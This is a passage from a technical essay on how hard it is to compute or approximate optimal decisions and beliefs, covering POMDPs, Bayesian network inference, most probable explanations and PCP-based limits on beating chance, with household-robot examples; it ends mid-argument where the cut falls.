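1. The process secretly picks one variable at random and a value for it, true or false.
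2. The agent and the coin set the variables in turn, and the agent sees every value. If the secret variable gets a different value from the one picked, the round ends without a reward. This happens half the time.
3. The process goes through the formula, and the agent restates the value of each variable as it comes up. If the agent misstates the secret variable, it loses all rewards from then on. Otherwise it earns 2 if the restated values make the formula true and 0 if they don't.

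An honest agent reaches the last stage half the time and receives a reward of 2 if it wins, so its expected reward per round equals its chance of winning the game. An agent that lies can make the formula come out true more often. But there are 2n equally likely secrets, and at least one of them exposes any given lie, so each lie carries a risk of at least 1/(2n) of ending the agent's rewards permanently. On average, an agent can therefore lie in at most about 2n rounds before it is caught. The average reward per round is at most 1, so lying adds at most 2n to the expected total reward, however many rounds there are.

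Over k rounds, OPT is at least k(1 − 2^(−c)) if the answer is yes, and at most k × 2^(−c) + 2n if it is no. As k grows, the 2n from lying becomes small by comparison. For example, with 30 variables, c = 4 and k = 2,000, OPT is at least 1,875 for yes and at most 125 + 60 = 185 for no. An algorithm with ε = 0.9 must then return at least 187.5 for yes, and can't return more than 185 for no. Its result would therefore be enough to tell yes from no, so the algorithm can't be efficient unless P equals PSPACE.

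### Utility between 0 and 1

None of this depends on unlimited rewards. In the problem with the guests, the robot's total reward is never more than 1, and OPT is either 1 or at most e^(−m). A principal can't make the problem easy just by limiting the rewards and accepting some fixed amount of expected loss. Suppose the owner of the house pays fifty dollars if every guest is satisfied, and accepts any policy with an expected loss of at most five dollars. If the formula is satisfiable, the robot must succeed with probability at least 0.9, which it can do only by finding settings that satisfy every wish. Even if the owner accepts an expected loss of forty-nine dollars, the robot must succeed at least one time in fifty, which is still impossible without such settings once there are at least four wishes.

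The additive guarantee of Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko doesn't conflict with this, because it requires a limit on how many states look alike to the agent, and in the empty house they all do.

The PSPACE result also holds when the total reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The reward in each round is at most 2, so the total over 2,000 rounds is at most 4,000. Dividing every reward by 4,000 makes OPT at least 0.468 when the answer is yes and at most 0.047 when it is no. With larger c and k, these two bounds approach 1/2 and 0. Therefore, unless P equals PSPACE, no efficient algorithm can compute OPT on this scale with a fixed additive error below 1/2.

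### An agent that only has to act

One objection is that the PSPACE theorem is about computing a number, and an agent that only has to choose its next action might never need that number.

But if an efficient agent could guarantee at least (1 − ε) × OPT on every POMDP, we could use it to estimate the number. The POMDP's tables contain all the probabilities, so a computer can simulate the world for the agent. It draws each new state at random, gives the agent the resulting observation, and adds up the rewards. The average over many runs estimates the agent's value.

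With ε = 0.9, we can set c = 10 and k = 1,000n in the construction above and divide all rewards by 2k. If the answer to the original question is yes, OPT is at least 0.499, so the agent's value is at least 0.0499. If the answer is no, every policy has value at most 0.0015. We simulate 10,000 runs of the agent and answer yes if the average reward is above 0.025. By a standard bound on the error of averages, the probability of a wrong answer is less than 1 in 50,000. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the POMDP, and each run takes polynomial time.

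An efficient near-optimal agent would therefore give an efficient randomized algorithm for every problem in PSPACE. This is slightly weaker than P = PSPACE because the algorithm is randomized, but complexity theorists find it about as hard to believe.

In the problem with the guests, one run of a deterministic agent is enough to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. We let the agent set the switches for all m² guests, then we test each combination on the formula. If the formula is satisfiable, at least one combination must satisfy it, because otherwise the agent's chance of success would be at most e^(−m), which would violate its guarantee. So an efficient deterministic agent with this guarantee would imply that P equals NP.

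The assumption that the agent is near-optimal on every POMDP is essential to these arguments, and some restricted classes of POMDPs do allow guarantees.

### A hard-coded agent

If the robot will only ever face one problem, a designer might also spend years looking for a good policy in advance and then build it into the robot, which would need little computation from then on. For exactly optimal policies, though, *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* shows that, most likely, no agent can carry out such a policy with polynomial time and memory while it acts, even after unlimited computation beforehand.

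A similar argument works for near-optimal policies. An agent is small if it is a program whose length and running time grow at most polynomially with the size of the POMDP's description. If every POMDP had a small near-optimal agent, even if nobody knew how to find it, then every "yes" to a question in PSPACE would have a short proof, namely the program for such an agent in the corresponding POMDP. We could check the proof by simulating the program 10,000 times and seeing whether its average reward is above 0.025. If the answer is no, every policy is worth at most 0.0015, so any program is very unlikely to pass.

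Complexity theorists call the class of questions with proofs of this kind MA, after Merlin, who can find any proof, and Arthur, who can only check proofs, using random numbers. The argument shows that if every POMDP had a near-optimal agent small enough to run efficiently, all of PSPACE would be inside MA. Researchers consider this very unlikely, because it would mean that a single short message could settle any question about a long game of moves and replies. If they are right, some POMDPs have no such agent, and no amount of design work or training will produce one.

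For the guests in the empty house, however, hard-coding works. A complete policy is a list of 300,000 switch settings, which is easy to store. Only finding the right list is hard, and a designer with enough time could do that once and for all. Stationary policies can be hard-coded too, because they are also short lists. Hard-coding fails only when a good policy must respond to exponentially many possible histories in ways that no short program can reproduce.

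Martin Mundhenk, one of Lusena's co-authors, studied policies with short descriptions in *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000), and his results are consistent with both arguments. He showed that computing the exact expected reward of a small policy is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. Simulation can still be used to evaluate an agent, because the gap in the construction is large enough that an estimate will do. If the values for yes and no differed by a billionth, as they can in the 1987 construction, 10,000 runs would not be enough to tell them apart.

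Mundhenk also showed that finding the best small policy is complete for NP^PP, the class of questions one can answer by guessing a short proof and checking it with a solver for PP problems. Without the restriction to small policies, the problem is PSPACE-complete. So if every POMDP had a small optimal policy, PSPACE would be no larger than NP^PP. The argument about near-optimal agents also uses a guess followed by an evaluation, but the evaluation relies on sampling instead of being exact. Its assumption is weaker, since near-optimality is easier to achieve than optimality. Its conclusion is stronger, since it would place PSPACE inside MA, which lies inside NP^PP.

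### How much has to be hidden

*The complexity of planning with partially-observable Markov decision processes* (Mundhenk, 2000) surveys the factors that affect how hard planning is, including how much the agent can observe and how compactly the problem is described. If the agent sees the full state and the description lists every state in a table, efficient algorithms find an optimal policy. The robot in the empty house is at the other extreme of observability, since it sees nothing.

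Assistance games lie in between, because in the game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues the robot sees the whole state of the world and only the human's θ is hidden. In the constructions of Lusena and colleagues, the hidden parts of the world keep changing, as each new guest's wish does, so their theorems don't automatically apply to this game. They do apply if the robot sees only part of the world and the human leaves it alone after giving it a task, because the problem is then an ordinary POMDP.

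*Multi-Environment MDPs with Prior and Universal Semantics* (2026) studies a case that is closer to the assistance game. The agent sees the full state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in, and the environment never changes. A robot is in a similar position if it can see everything in the house but doesn't know whether its owner wants apples or oranges, since her responses will depend on which she wants. The paper shows that even with only two environments, no efficient algorithm can compute the optimal value to whatever precision is requested, unless P equals NP.

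An efficient algorithm would have to reach any requested precision in time polynomial in the number of digits in the request. The request is written in binary, so about 30 digits are enough to ask for an error below a billionth. Like the 1987 result, this one concerns very fine precision. It doesn't show that coming within 1% of optimal is hard for the robot.

Finding a near-optimal plan can be hard even when the world is fully observed, if its description is compact. A house with 40 switches has 2⁴⁰ states, about a trillion, but a description of how each action affects each switch may fit on a page. For fully observed problems described in this way, Lusena and colleagues prove that finding a policy within any fixed additive constant of optimal is EXP-hard, where EXP is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time. Since P and EXP are known to differ, no polynomial-time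 algorithm can find such a policy for every problem of this kind, and this conclusion needs no unproven assumption.

Unlike the results for POMDPs, however, this theorem relies on enormous rewards. The proof uses a reward of 2^(2^(s+k+1)), where s is the size of a circuit that describes the problem and k is the permitted error. With s = 10 and k = 1, the reward has 1,234 digits. The guaranteed difference in value between yes and no instances is a tiny fraction of that reward, so it may be nearly zero when rewards are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about a principal whose utility is bounded.

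Compact descriptions also make hard-coding more difficult. Liberatore (2002) concludes that for some of these problems, optimal policies require exponential space, even if the policy is compressed in the same way as the problem. His result is about exactly optimal policies, so it does not rule out small agents that are nearly optimal.

### Tasks without an end

Every task so far has had a last step, but a household robot may work for as long as it lasts. One natural measure of its value is its long-run average reward per step. No algorithm can approximate OPT on this measure, however much time it is given.

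This follows from work by Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether an agent that acts for an unlimited time, with only probabilistic information about the state, has a policy that meets a given target. Lusena and colleagues use the construction from an earlier version of this work to rule out approximation as well. The construction starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given computer program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can always answer this question.

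For any program and any small δ above 0, one can construct a POMDP without observations whose average rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the program stops, exactly one time-dependent policy has an average reward of at least 1 − δ, and all others have at most δ. If the program never stops, every policy has an average reward of at most δ. With δ = 0.05, an algorithm that guaranteed a tenth of OPT would return at least 0.095 if the program stops and at most 0.05 if it doesn't, so it would solve the halting problem.

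Approximation becomes possible, though still not efficient, when the agent occasionally sees the true state. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026), in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs*, study POMDPs in which the agent has some chance of observing the true state at every step. They give an exponential-time algorithm that approximates the long-run average. They also prove that the problem is complete for EXPTIME (also called EXP), so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, whether or not P equals NP.

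Discounting also makes approximation possible, because it limits how much the distant future can matter. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and R, and let γ be the discount factor. Everything the agent could earn after the first H steps adds at most

γ^H × R/(1 − γ)

to a policy's value. A policy that is optimal for the first H steps, and arbitrary afterwards, is therefore within that amount of OPT. To bring the loss down to ε, it is enough to plan for

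H = ln(R/(ε(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ)

steps, rounded up. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the total reward can't exceed 10, and planning 44 steps ahead brings the agent within 0.1 of optimal. With γ = 0.99, the total can't exceed 100, and the agent must plan 459 steps ahead to come within 1.

This doesn't contradict Madani, Hanks and Condon, whose result also covers discounted rewards. They consider whether some policy exceeds an exact target. If OPT equals the target, approximations will never settle the question, however small their error.

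The time needed to look ahead grows exponentially with H. If the agent has two actions and two possible observations, there are 4⁴⁵⁹ (about 10²⁷⁶) sequences of actions and observations to consider over 459 steps, too many for any computer. The search is still efficient in the technical sense that its running time grows only polynomially with the number of states, because H doesn't depend on the size of the POMDP when γ, R and ε are fixed. An efficient algorithm can therefore give an additive guarantee for every POMDP on a fixed scale and with a fixed discount factor.

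A multiplicative guarantee is still infeasible with discounting. In the problem with 10,000 guests, discounting reduces the values for yes and no by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. With γ = 0.99, an additive guarantee becomes easy. The reward comes after 310,000 steps and is worth about 10⁻¹³⁵³, so a robot that ignores the guests loses almost nothing. If the principal is more patient, with γ = 1 − 1/310,000, the reward keeps about 37% of its value. An additive guarantee with ε = 0.3 then requires the robot to find settings that satisfy every wish, if any exist.

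## How hard is it to approximate the beliefs that expected utility is computed from?

When the description of a POMDP lists every state in a table, updating beliefs is the easy part, because Bayes' rule takes a few arithmetic operations for each pair of states and the tables already have an entry for each pair. But such a table is impractical for the house with 40 switches, so a robot there needs a more compact description of its uncertainty. Computing a single probability from a compact description may take exponential time, which would make even a simple choice between two bets hard.

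### Bayesian networks

The usual compact description of beliefs is a Bayesian network. It has one variable for each uncertain fact and arrows between some of the variables, and following the arrows never leads back to the same variable. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows pointing to it. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values. The probability that all the variables take particular values is the product of the matching table entries.

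*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout 2011) gives a medical example with seven variables and fictitious numbers. A patient has metastatic cancer with probability 0.2. The probability of a brain tumour is 0.2 with cancer and 0.05 without it, and the probability of a severe headache is 0.7 with a tumour and 0.3 without one. The network has four other variables, such as the result of a brain scan. Its tables list 20 numbers, which determine the probabilities of all 192 combinations of values. In a larger network of 40 yes-or-no variables with at most two parents each, 160 numbers are enough to determine the probabilities of about a trillion combinations.

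The observed values are the evidence, e. The conditional probability of a hypothesis h given the evidence, also called its posterior probability, is

Pr(h | e) = Pr(h and e) / Pr(e).

In the medical example, the probability of a tumour is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08 before any observation. The probability of a tumour together with a severe headache is 0.08 × 0.7 = 0.056, and the probability of a severe headache from any cause is 0.056 + 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.332. A patient with a severe headache therefore has a tumour with probability 0.056/0.332, or about 0.17.

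Computing such probabilities is called inference. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of the unobserved variables' values always works, but each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference is NP-hard. One way to show this is to turn a logical formula into a network. Each variable of the formula becomes a fair coin, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose parents are its inputs and whose probability table is its truth table. The variable for the whole formula is true with probability s/2ⁿ, where n is the number of coins and s is the number of ways to set them that make the formula true. This probability is above 0 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Multiplying it by 2ⁿ gives s, so exact inference is also hard for #P, the class of problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem,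 as Chavez and Cooper (1990) note in *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks*.

### Approximate probabilities

An estimate of a probability p has an additive error of at most ε if it lies within ε of p. It has a relative error of at most ε if it lies between p/(1 + ε) and p × (1 + ε). The table, based on Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016), shows how hard each guarantee is to achieve.

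| | Additive error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Without evidence | Random sampling achieves any fixed ε | NP-hard for every ε |
| With evidence | NP-hard for every ε below 1/2 | NP-hard for every ε |

When there is no evidence to condition on, sampling works because a network, like a POMDP, is easy to simulate. A computer draws a value for each variable from its table, parents before children. After about 38,000 such simulations, the share in which h is true is within 0.01 of h's probability, with 99.9% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

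A relative guarantee is harder to meet because the estimate must distinguish a tiny probability from zero. It must be 0 if the probability is 0 and positive if the probability is even one in a trillion. An efficient algorithm with any relative guarantee could therefore determine whether a formula is satisfiable.

Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning*, proved that approximation is also hard for many formulas that are easy to satisfy, including formulas without negation. For example, suppose the host of the dinner party, who can't invite both members of any quarrelling pair, tosses a fair coin to decide whether to invite each person on the list. The probability of a party without quarrels is above 0, since all the coins may come up "don't invite". To estimate that probability with a small relative error, we have to estimate how many guest lists are free of quarrels.

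Suppose we now replace each of the 100 people on the list with a family of 300. If two people quarrelled, every member of one family quarrels with every member of the other. Let m be the largest number of families that can be represented at a party without a quarrel. There are at least (2³⁰⁰ − 1)^m quarrel-free guest lists, and at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as many. Raising m by one multiplies both bounds by almost 2³⁰⁰, so we can still find m from an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 2⁹⁹ in either direction. m is also the largest number of people the host could invite from the original list without a quarrel, and finding that number is NP-hard.

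### Rare evidence

Approximating probabilities conditioned on evidence is hard even when additive error is allowed. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an additive error of at most ε for any ε below 1/2. This result can't be extended to ε = 1/2, because an algorithm that always returns 1/2 is never off by more than that. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, adds that efficient randomized algorithms can't give the guarantee either, unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms.

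A small example shows why. Let X be a fair coin with values 0 and 1, and let φ be a formula on 20 fair bits. A robot learns that one of two things happened:

- X is 1 and φ is true.
- X is 0 and 30 further fair coins all landed heads.

If exactly one setting of the bits satisfies φ, the first event has probability 1/2 × 2⁻²⁰ and the second has probability 1/2 × 2⁻³⁰. The first is 1,024 times as likely, so the posterior probability of X = 1 is 1,024/1,025, or about 0.999. If more settings satisfy φ, the posterior is higher. If none does, the first event is impossible and the posterior is 0. An estimate with an additive error of at most 0.49 is therefore above 1/2 if φ is satisfiable and below 1/2 if it isn't. To allow errors closer to 1/2, we add more coins.

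With 20 bits, a computer can try all 1,048,576 settings. But the same construction works for a formula on 200 bits with 210 further coins, and no computer can try 2²⁰⁰ settings. The network is still small, with a single evidence variable and at most three parents per variable. Kwisthout states that Dagum and Luby's proof also works within these limits.

Other kinds of network are hard too. In a polytree, at most one path connects any two variables, and exact inference is easy if every variable has a short list of possible values. *Inference in Hybrid Networks* (2013) shows that if a polytree also includes continuous quantities, such as weights, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an additive error below 1/2 unless P equals NP. The proof encodes the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given total.

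The obvious way to use sampling with evidence is rejection sampling, which simulates the network as before but keeps only the draws in which the evidence occurs. The evidence occurs about once in two million draws if one setting satisfies φ, and about once in two billion if none does. With 100 bits and one satisfying setting, a computer that makes a billion draws a second would take about eighty trillion years, on average, to produce the first draw it could keep.

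Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, give the number of draws needed to estimate a probability p with relative error ε and confidence 1 − α:

N = 4 ln(2/α) / (ε²p).

Estimating the probability of the evidence in the 20-bit example to within 10%, with 99% confidence, takes about 4.4 billion draws. One can't calculate the required number of draws, N, in advance without knowing p, the probability being estimated. Dagum and Chavez note that it is NP-hard even to determine whether N is finite.

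More refined methods have the same difficulty. Likelihood weighting keeps every draw, but fixes the evidence as observed and weights each draw by how probable the evidence is given that draw. In the example, a draw gets weight 1 if it fits one of the two events and 0 otherwise, so nearly all draws get 0. Another approach starts from a case that fits the evidence and changes one variable at a time. It could start with X = 0 and 30 heads, but X can't switch to 1 until the bits satisfy φ, which may take millions of changes.

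In practice, agents often have evidence that was very unlikely in advance. If a robot makes 100 yes-or-no observations, each about as likely as not, the sequence it sees has a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. This rules out rejection sampling, but it doesn't by itself make inference hard. If the observations are independent clues to a single fact, such as which fruit the owner likes, Bayes' rule can process them one at a time. Efficient methods also exist for Bayesian networks with a nearly tree-like structure (bounded treewidth), and for those with few observed variables and no probabilities close to 0 or 1.

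### A bet on the coin

An agent might make good decisions without computing a posterior, just as it can plan without computing OPT. But suppose the robot has to predict X, and its owner gets a utility of 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If one setting satisfies φ, predicting 1 has an expected utility of 0.999 and predicting 0 has an expected utility of 0.001. If no setting does, predicting 1 has an expected utility of 0 and predicting 0 has an expected utility of 1.

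A robot that guarantees even 1% of the optimal value must therefore predict 1 if φ is satisfiable and 0 if it isn't. We can determine from its prediction whether φ is satisfiable, although it never reports a probability. So no efficient deterministic agent can guarantee this unless P equals NP. A robot that flips a coin gets 0.5 on average for any formula, and efficient agents can't guarantee appreciably more unless NP problems have efficient randomized algorithms.

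*Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) has a related result about computing a decision's value rather than making the decision. When a decision-maker sees several observations and then chooses an action, approximating the expected reward within any factor would determine whether a formula is satisfiable.

These guarantees apply to the robot's choice after it has seen the evidence. The value V(π) of a whole policy also counts the cases in which the evidence never appears. If the robot faces the bet only when the evidence occurs, a policy of always predicting 0 loses less than one two-millionth of a unit in expectation. That policy meets an additive guarantee with ε = 0.01, though it almost always loses the bet when φ has a satisfying setting. As with discounting, a multiplicative guarantee is no easier to meet if the bet is the owner's only source of utility. But if the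 robot earns a few units elsewhere, the bet hardly affects the ratio.

An approximate standard has to specify whether its tolerance applies to the policy as a whole or to each decision, because a tolerance on the whole policy allows very poor decisions in rare situations. Exact maximization does not require this choice, since a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal after every history that has a positive probability under it.

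The bet lets us use a near-optimal agent as a satisfiability solver. Conversely, an agent with a fast satisfiability solver could form good beliefs. *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* (Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi, 2019) explains that a randomized algorithm with such a solver can efficiently estimate the number of satisfying settings with a small relative error. The same method applies to networks, and the ratio of two estimates approximates a conditional probability. Approximate inference is therefore probably easier than near-optimal planning with perfect memory, which is PSPACE-hard.

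### Settling for the likeliest explanation

Instead of computing probabilities, an agent could look for the most probable explanation of what it has observed, which assigns a value to every unobserved variable, and act as if that explanation were true. Solomon Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding this explanation is NP-hard, even if every variable has two possible values, at most two parents and at most two children.

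Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an explanation whose probability is at least a fixed fraction, however small, of the highest possible. When there is evidence, the network for a formula shows why. If we observe that the formula is true, only satisfying settings have a positive probability, so an algorithm that guarantees even a billionth of the highest probability must return one of them.

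An explanation could also be close to the best one by agreeing with it on most variables. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2015) reports that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee agreement on even one variable in networks whose variables have up to three possible values.

The problem becomes harder if the explanation may leave some variables out. A robot may need to identify which of several faults stopped the furnace, but not the temperature in every pipe. It then has to choose an explanation and add up the probabilities of all the possible values of the variables left out. *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (Park and Darwiche, 2011) shows that this problem is complete for NP^PP, as is finding the best small policy. On polytrees, the explanation problem is still NP-complete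 and hard to approximate.

Kwisthout's 2011 paper uses these results against an argument from cognitive science that concedes finding the best explanation is NP-hard but assumes the mind approximates it. Kwisthout calls this assumption "fundamentally flawed", because finding a good enough explanation is also NP-hard for any reasonable definition of "good enough". But restricting the network or its probabilities can make the problem tractable.

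Even the most probable explanation can be a poor basis for a decision. Suppose an alarm goes off, and the most probable explanation, with probability 0.3, is a flat battery. Seven other explanations have probability 0.1 each, and all of them involve a fire. A robot that acts on the most probable explanation changes the battery, although the house is on fire with probability 0.7.

### What an error in belief costs

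An agent with accurate beliefs can make good decisions. Let P be the true posterior given the network and the evidence, and let Q be the agent's approximation of it. The total variation distance δ between them is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Let R be the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. An agent that chooses the best action according to Q loses at most 2δR in expected utility compared with the best action according to P.

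The proof has two steps. For any action a, let E_P(a) and E_Q(a) be its expected utilities under P and Q, and let u(s) be its utility in state s, measured from the worst outcome, so that u(s) lies between 0 and R. Then

E_P(a) − E_Q(a) = Σ (P(s) − Q(s)) · u(s) ≤ δR.

The inequality holds because only states with P(s) > Q(s) add to the sum, and these differences total δ. The same bound holds with P and Q exchanged, so the two expected utilities of any action differ by at most δR. Now let a* be the best action under P and b the best under Q. Then

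E_P(b) ≥ E_Q(b) − δR ≥ E_Q(a*) − δR ≥ E_P(a*) − 2δR.

The middle step holds because b is the best action under Q. If the agent only finds an action whose expected utility under Q is within η of the best, its loss is at most 2δR + η, where 2δR comes from the error in its beliefs and η from the error in its choice.

The fruit problem shows that the factor of 2 is necessary. The true probability of apples is 0.6. If the robot can't ask and its estimate is 0.5, it regards the fruits as equally good and may buy oranges, which are worth 4 in expectation, while apples are worth 6. Here δ is 0.1 and R is 10, so the loss of 2 equals the bound. With any estimate above 0.5, the robot would buy apples and lose nothing.

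An agent choosing between two fruits needs to know only whether the probability of apples is above a threshold, here 0.5. Comparing a probability with a threshold exactly is PP-complete. But if the probability of apples lies between 0.49 and 0.51, choosing the wrong fruit lowers expected utility by at most 0.2. Chakraborty and colleagues propose accepting either answer in such a gap, and show that this makes the comparison feasible with a satisfiability solver.

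The bound is weak when the range of utility is large. In the example of the house that the robot could burn down, the range R is 1,000,100, so the bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 unit only if the robot's beliefs are accurate to within about 0.0000005. If there is no evidence to condition on, sampling can estimate the probability of a fire that precisely, but it takes about 15 trillion draws for 99.9% confidence.

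### What are the agent's own beliefs?

The expected-utility standard uses the agent's own probabilities, but it isn't obvious what these are if the agent never computes the posterior. Suppose a robot has to predict X when φ has 200 bits and exactly one satisfying setting, which nobody has found. The network its designers built in as its prior implies a posterior of 0.999 for X = 1. A quick estimation routine in the robot returns 0.3. When offered bets, the robot predicts 1 only if the prize for a correct 1 is more than nine times the prize for a correct 0, as an expected-utility maximizer would if its probability for X = 1 were 0.1.

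If the prize is 5 for correctly predicting 1 and 1 for correctly predicting 0, the robot predicts 0. This is a serious mistake under the posterior, where predicting 1 is worth almost 5. It is also a mistake under the robot's own estimate, since 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 is more than 0.7. Predicting 0 is optimal only under the probability implied by the robot's choices, since 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 is less than 0.9.

If the agent's beliefs are whatever follows from its prior and its observations, the standard is nontrivial and all the hardness results apply. An agent can then meet the standard without knowing facts it hasn't observed, but it can fail by not working out what its prior and observations imply. The robot has all the information that determines whether φ is satisfiable, but fails because it can't finish the calculation in time. This reading also requires the agent to have a definite prior. It clearly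 has one if its designers wrote one down, but otherwise this may be unclear.

If the agent's beliefs are the estimates it produces, the bet is easy, because choosing the best prediction for any estimate takes only two multiplications and a comparison. But the standard then doesn't constrain the estimate. A household robot that always estimates that its owner wants nothing can stay idle all day and count as optimal. The estimates may also be inconsistent. If the routine that produces them returns probabilities of 0.3 for X = 1 and 0.6 for X = 0, there is no single expected utility to maximize.

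An agent might also be able to sample from its beliefs without being able to compute probabilities. Huggins notes that, under reasonable assumptions, some distributions are easy to sample but hard to compute. Such an agent can still estimate each action's expected utility by averaging over its samples. But this doesn't help with the bet on X, because a few samples from the true posterior would reveal whether φ is satisfiable.

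We could require the estimates to be within δ of the true posterior. An agent that chooses the best action according to its estimates would then lose at most 2δR, but Dagum and Luby's theorem shows that no efficient agent can guarantee such accuracy for any δ below 1/2. A weaker rule would require accuracy only when the evidence has a probability above some threshold, such as one in a thousand. Rejection sampling can then estimate the probability of a single hypothesis to within 0.01 with about 38 million draws. Most long histories are much less probable than that threshold, though, so the rule would stop applying to a household robot soon after it starts work.

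If the agent's beliefs are the odds its choices reveal, the standard requires only that its choices be consistent with some probabilities. An efficient agent can meet this requirement by being certain of something arbitrary. For example, a robot could bet as if every fair bit were sure to be 0. To find its odds on a formula, it would set all the bits to 0 and check whether the formula is true. Its bets on formulas would never contradict one another, and it would maximize expected utility by the beliefs they reveal, but it would risk a thousand dollars of its owner's money to win one dollar if a fair bit came up 0.

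## Can an efficient agent at least be required to beat chance?

In the bet on X, a robot that flips a coin wins half the time. A principal who can't have a near-optimal agent might still ask for one that does better than chance. The baseline-normalized score is 0 for the baseline and 1 for an optimal policy, so this means asking for a score above 0, or for some fixed score such as 0.01.

### Spot-checking a proof

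Whether an efficient agent can meet even this requirement depends on the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem, a 1990s result about how little of a proof one needs to read to check it.

Suppose someone claims that three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. A suitable colouring proves the claim, and a checker can verify it by comparing the two ends of every link. A checker who looked at only a few links would probably miss one mistake among a million. The PCP theorem gives a way to rewrite the proof so that the checker needs to read only a fixed number of bits, chosen at random, however large the network is. Amireddy, Behera and colleagues (2026) prove it for this colouring problem in *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem*. The rewritten proof is only polynomially longer. A correct proof of a true claim always passes, while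 any attempted proof of a false claim fails at least half the time, so the chance that it passes twenty independent checks is at most about one in a million. Every problem in NP translates into this colouring problem, so the same holds for all of them.

The theorem amounts to a gap reduction. The number of coins grows logarithmically with the network's size, so there are only polynomially many possible checks, and each check is a constraint on the few bits it reads. If an agent chooses the bits, some choice satisfies every constraint when the claim is true, but no choice satisfies more than half when it is false. An algorithm that satisfied more than half whenever all could be satisfied would therefore solve every problem in NP. An ordinary 3SAT formula has no such gap, which is why Lusena and colleagues needed a chain of m² guests.

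### Wishes about three lamps

Johan Håstad showed in 2001 that a checker can test a proof by reading only three bits of it and noting whether an odd or an even number of them are 1. For any ε above 0, a correct proof passes with probability 1 − ε instead of always, and an attempted proof of a false claim passes with probability at most 1/2 + ε. In *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness*, Fei, Minzer and Wang (2026) state this result in terms of parity equations, saying that it is NP-hard to tell whether some setting of the variables satisfies a fraction 1 − ε of the equations or no setting satisfies more than 1/2 + ε.

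Suppose the owner of a house has a long list of wishes about its lamps. Each wish names three lamps and asks for an odd number of them to be on, or for an even number. Her utility is the share of wishes that the robot satisfies. Coin flips satisfy each wish with probability 1/2, so the baseline is 0.5. If the best setting satisfies 99% of the wishes, no efficient robot can guarantee more than 51% unless P equals NP. Its guaranteed score is then at most

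(0.51 − 0.5) / (0.99 − 0.5) ≈ 0.02.

With ε = 0.001 the limit is about 0.002, and a smaller ε brings it as close to 0 as one likes.

Conflicts among the wishes make this hard. If some setting satisfies all the wishes, the robot can find it efficiently by treating them as simultaneous equations and eliminating one variable at a time. That method fails when even a small share of the equations conflict with the rest, because nobody knows which ones to leave out.

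A threshold for 3SAT follows from the one for parity. The equation "an odd number of x, y and z are true" rules out four of the eight settings of x, y and z. We can replace it with four clauses, each ruling out one of these settings. If the equation holds, so do all four clauses, and if it fails, exactly three of them hold. A setting that satisfies a fraction s of the equations therefore satisfies a fraction

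s + (3/4)(1 − s) = 3/4 + s/4

of the clauses. When s is 1 − ε this is 1 − ε/4, and when s is 1/2 + ε it is 7/8 + ε/4. Random choice satisfies 7/8 of the clauses, because only one setting in eight makes a clause false.

Håstad also proved, by a separate argument, the stronger result that satisfying more than 7/8 + ε of the clauses is NP-hard even when the whole formula is satisfiable. An efficient agent's guaranteed score is then at most ε/(1/8) = 8ε, since OPT = 1 and the baseline is 7/8.

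For 3SAT, a coin meets every multiplicative guarantee that tolerates a loss of 1/8 or more, so a robot that guarantees 87.5% of the optimum guarantees no more than a coin does. No efficient agent can meet a stricter guarantee. For the lamps, the threshold is a loss of 1/2. In both classes, a coin meets every multiplicative guarantee that an efficient agent can meet.

These thresholds depend only on the assumption that P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that 3SAT has an algorithm faster than 2^(cn) for every fixed c above 0, where n is the number of variables. This would refute the exponential-time hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. But the new running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so the result doesn't affect Håstad's thresholds.

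### An advantage that shrinks

Håstad's theorem rules out any fixed margin over chance, but an efficient robot can still beat chance slightly. Håstad and Venkatesh devoted a 2004 paper to the size of this advantage.

The robot can easily guarantee that it does at least as well as chance. It sets the lamps one at a time. For each lamp, it calculates how many wishes it would satisfy on average with the lamp on and with the lamp off, if it then set each remaining lamp by coin toss. It picks the option with the higher average. This average starts at half the wishes and never falls, so the final setting satisfies at least half.

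To do better, the robot can draw many random settings and keep the best. Suppose there are a million wishes, no two about the same three lamps. Each wish comes true with probability 1/2, and any two are independent, so the number of satisfied wishes has a standard deviation of

√1,000,000 / 2 = 500.

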